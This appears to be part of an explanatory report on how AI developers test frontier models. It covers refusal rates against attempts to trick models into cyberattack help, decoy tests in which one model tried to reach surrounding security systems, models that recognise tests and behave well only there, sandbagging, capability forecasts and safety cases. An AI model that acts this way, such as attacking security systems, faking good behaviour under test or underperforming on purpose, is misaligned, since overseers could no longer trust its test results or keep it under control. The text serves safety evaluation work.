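Some of these tests concern misuse. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of test requests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If ten attempts each had an 8.5 per cent chance of success and were independent, at least one would succeed 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections that might stop them.

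Other tests examine what the model does on its own initiative. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face incident and set up decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never tried to reach them.

A result of zero is encouraging but doesn't rule out rare misbehaviour. A model that misbehaved in 1 per cent of such situations would have a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 tests in a row. In 10,000 similar situations, it would misbehave about 100 times.

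Tests can also leave out the situations that matter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on long tasks. Employees using it saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests hadn't covered. OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests based on those failures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the company has also extended its tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, but that the testing still has limits.

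### If the model knows it is a test

Evidence about a model's propensities is much weaker if the model can distinguish tests from real use. It might behave well in tests, either to avoid correction or because it has learned what testers like to see, and still misbehave in real use.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would misbehave in real use. A model that would misbehave always passes the test if it recognises that it is being tested, and passes 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A well-behaved model always passes. The table gives the tester's estimate of the chance of misbehaviour after the model passes.

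| How often a badly behaved model would recognise the test | Chance that the model would misbehave, after it passes |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.4% |
| Half the time | 12.1% |
| 90% of the time | 18.5% |
| Always | 20% |

If a model always recognises the test, a tester learns nothing from a pass. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

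Capability tests have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 by having a model grade 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. He thought this would stop being true when the danger was greatest.

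A verified success is good evidence of a model's capability even if the model knows it is being tested. For example, a model can't fake a working attack on a browser if the testers run the attack and check the result. But a model that knows about the test could fake failures and good behaviour, which are the results that safety arguments depend on.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer combines these kinds of evidence. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, the way it trained the current ones and direct tests of their behaviour. The limitations it lists include the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Either would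 undermine the argument and be hard to detect with the same behavioural tests.

Anthropic has raised its overall risk estimate in response to outside evidence. In July 2026, it assessed the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low. When it released Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

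### How good are forecasts of capability?

Companies also need to forecast what their next model will be able to do, because some safeguards take months to build. People can check these outcome forecasts within months.

Two people forecast Mythos Preview's time horizon from public information. On 7 April 2026, before METR had published a result, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, estimated about 16 hours by comparing the general test scores of 19 models with their METR horizons and extending the pattern. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview. It noted that Mythos Preview had completed two out of three research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours.

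The forecast of 87 hours appears to have been too high, since it is well above METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. But METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons that long, so the result doesn't fully refute the forecast. The result doesn't confirm Donahue's figure either, because "at least 16 hours" allows for a considerably longer horizon.

Experts have also guessed too low. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. Their median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, was 14 per cent, but AI systems reached 33 per cent. This is one test, so it can't show that the panel is always too cautious, and a score may rise because people have improved the software around a model as well as the model itself.

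ARC Prize also misjudged what kind of progress to expect. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games the AI could finish. Astra, using the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning effort, needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of levels.

| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue, time horizon of Mythos Preview | About 16 hours | At least 16 hours |
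| *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the same | 87 hours | At least 16 hours, interval 8.5–55 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | 14% | 33% |
| ARC Prize, actions needed in ARC-AGI-3 | AI needs more than people | Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels |

Overall, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. With it included, these cases show errors in both directions. There are too few to calculate how accurate such forecasts usually are, and people are more likely to remember the striking misses.

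An error in the forecast capability level can also look smaller when it is measured in time. If time horizons double every four months, they grow from 16 hours to 87 hours in about ten months. A company that prepared for 87 hours when the true figure was 16 would have its safeguards ready about ten months early, and a company that made the opposite mistake would be about ten months late. This is a reason to plan for a level somewhat above the median forecast.

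### Safety cases before training ends

By September 2026, OpenAI wanted to apply this reasoning to training as well as release, since a capable model can cause harm before any customer uses it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any large reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results.

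OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complicated new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An aircraft engineer can test a wing until it breaks and expect the next one from the same factory to break at about the same load, but AI developers change the model between safety cases, so evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

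OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and begun to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's standards. This is some evidence that the reviews can affect decisions, although OpenAI sets the standards and decides whether its models meet them.

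### When the model is more capable than its assessors

Assessors can establish lower bounds for a model that is more capable than they are if checking a result is easier than producing it. Someone who could not have found a flaw in a browser can see whether an attack that exploits it works. Other results are harder to check. An assessor who can't tell whether the design for a new molecule would work has to pay a laboratory to test it.

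Measuring how far the model exceeds people is harder. METR grades most of its tasks by how long human experts take, which is impossible for a task no expert can finish. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold refers to the world's leading specialists, so it doesn't distinguish a model that barely matches them from one that is far better.

Inability arguments weaken most when the model is more capable than its assessors. A claim that every route to a harm requires a certain step depends on the assessors' knowledge of the routes, and the model might know another one. Assessors would also find it harder to detect sandbagging. They can train an ordinary model on correct answers, which makes deliberate failure harder to keep up, but they can't do this for problems whose answers they don't know.

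Evidence about propensity would also weaken, because a model that understood its assessors better than they understood it would probably recognise most of their tests. The assessors would then be near the bottom of the table on test recognition, where good behaviour hardly changes the estimate. Recording the model's behaviour in real use, where its actions have real consequences, would help, but a model waiting for a better opportunity could behave well there too.

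Assessors may be able to get help from other AI systems. Anthropic's August risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its own models. Such a review can catch errors that people miss, and anyone can check an error once it has been pointed out. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, people need evidence about the reviewer's own ability and propensity before they can decide how much to trust that result.
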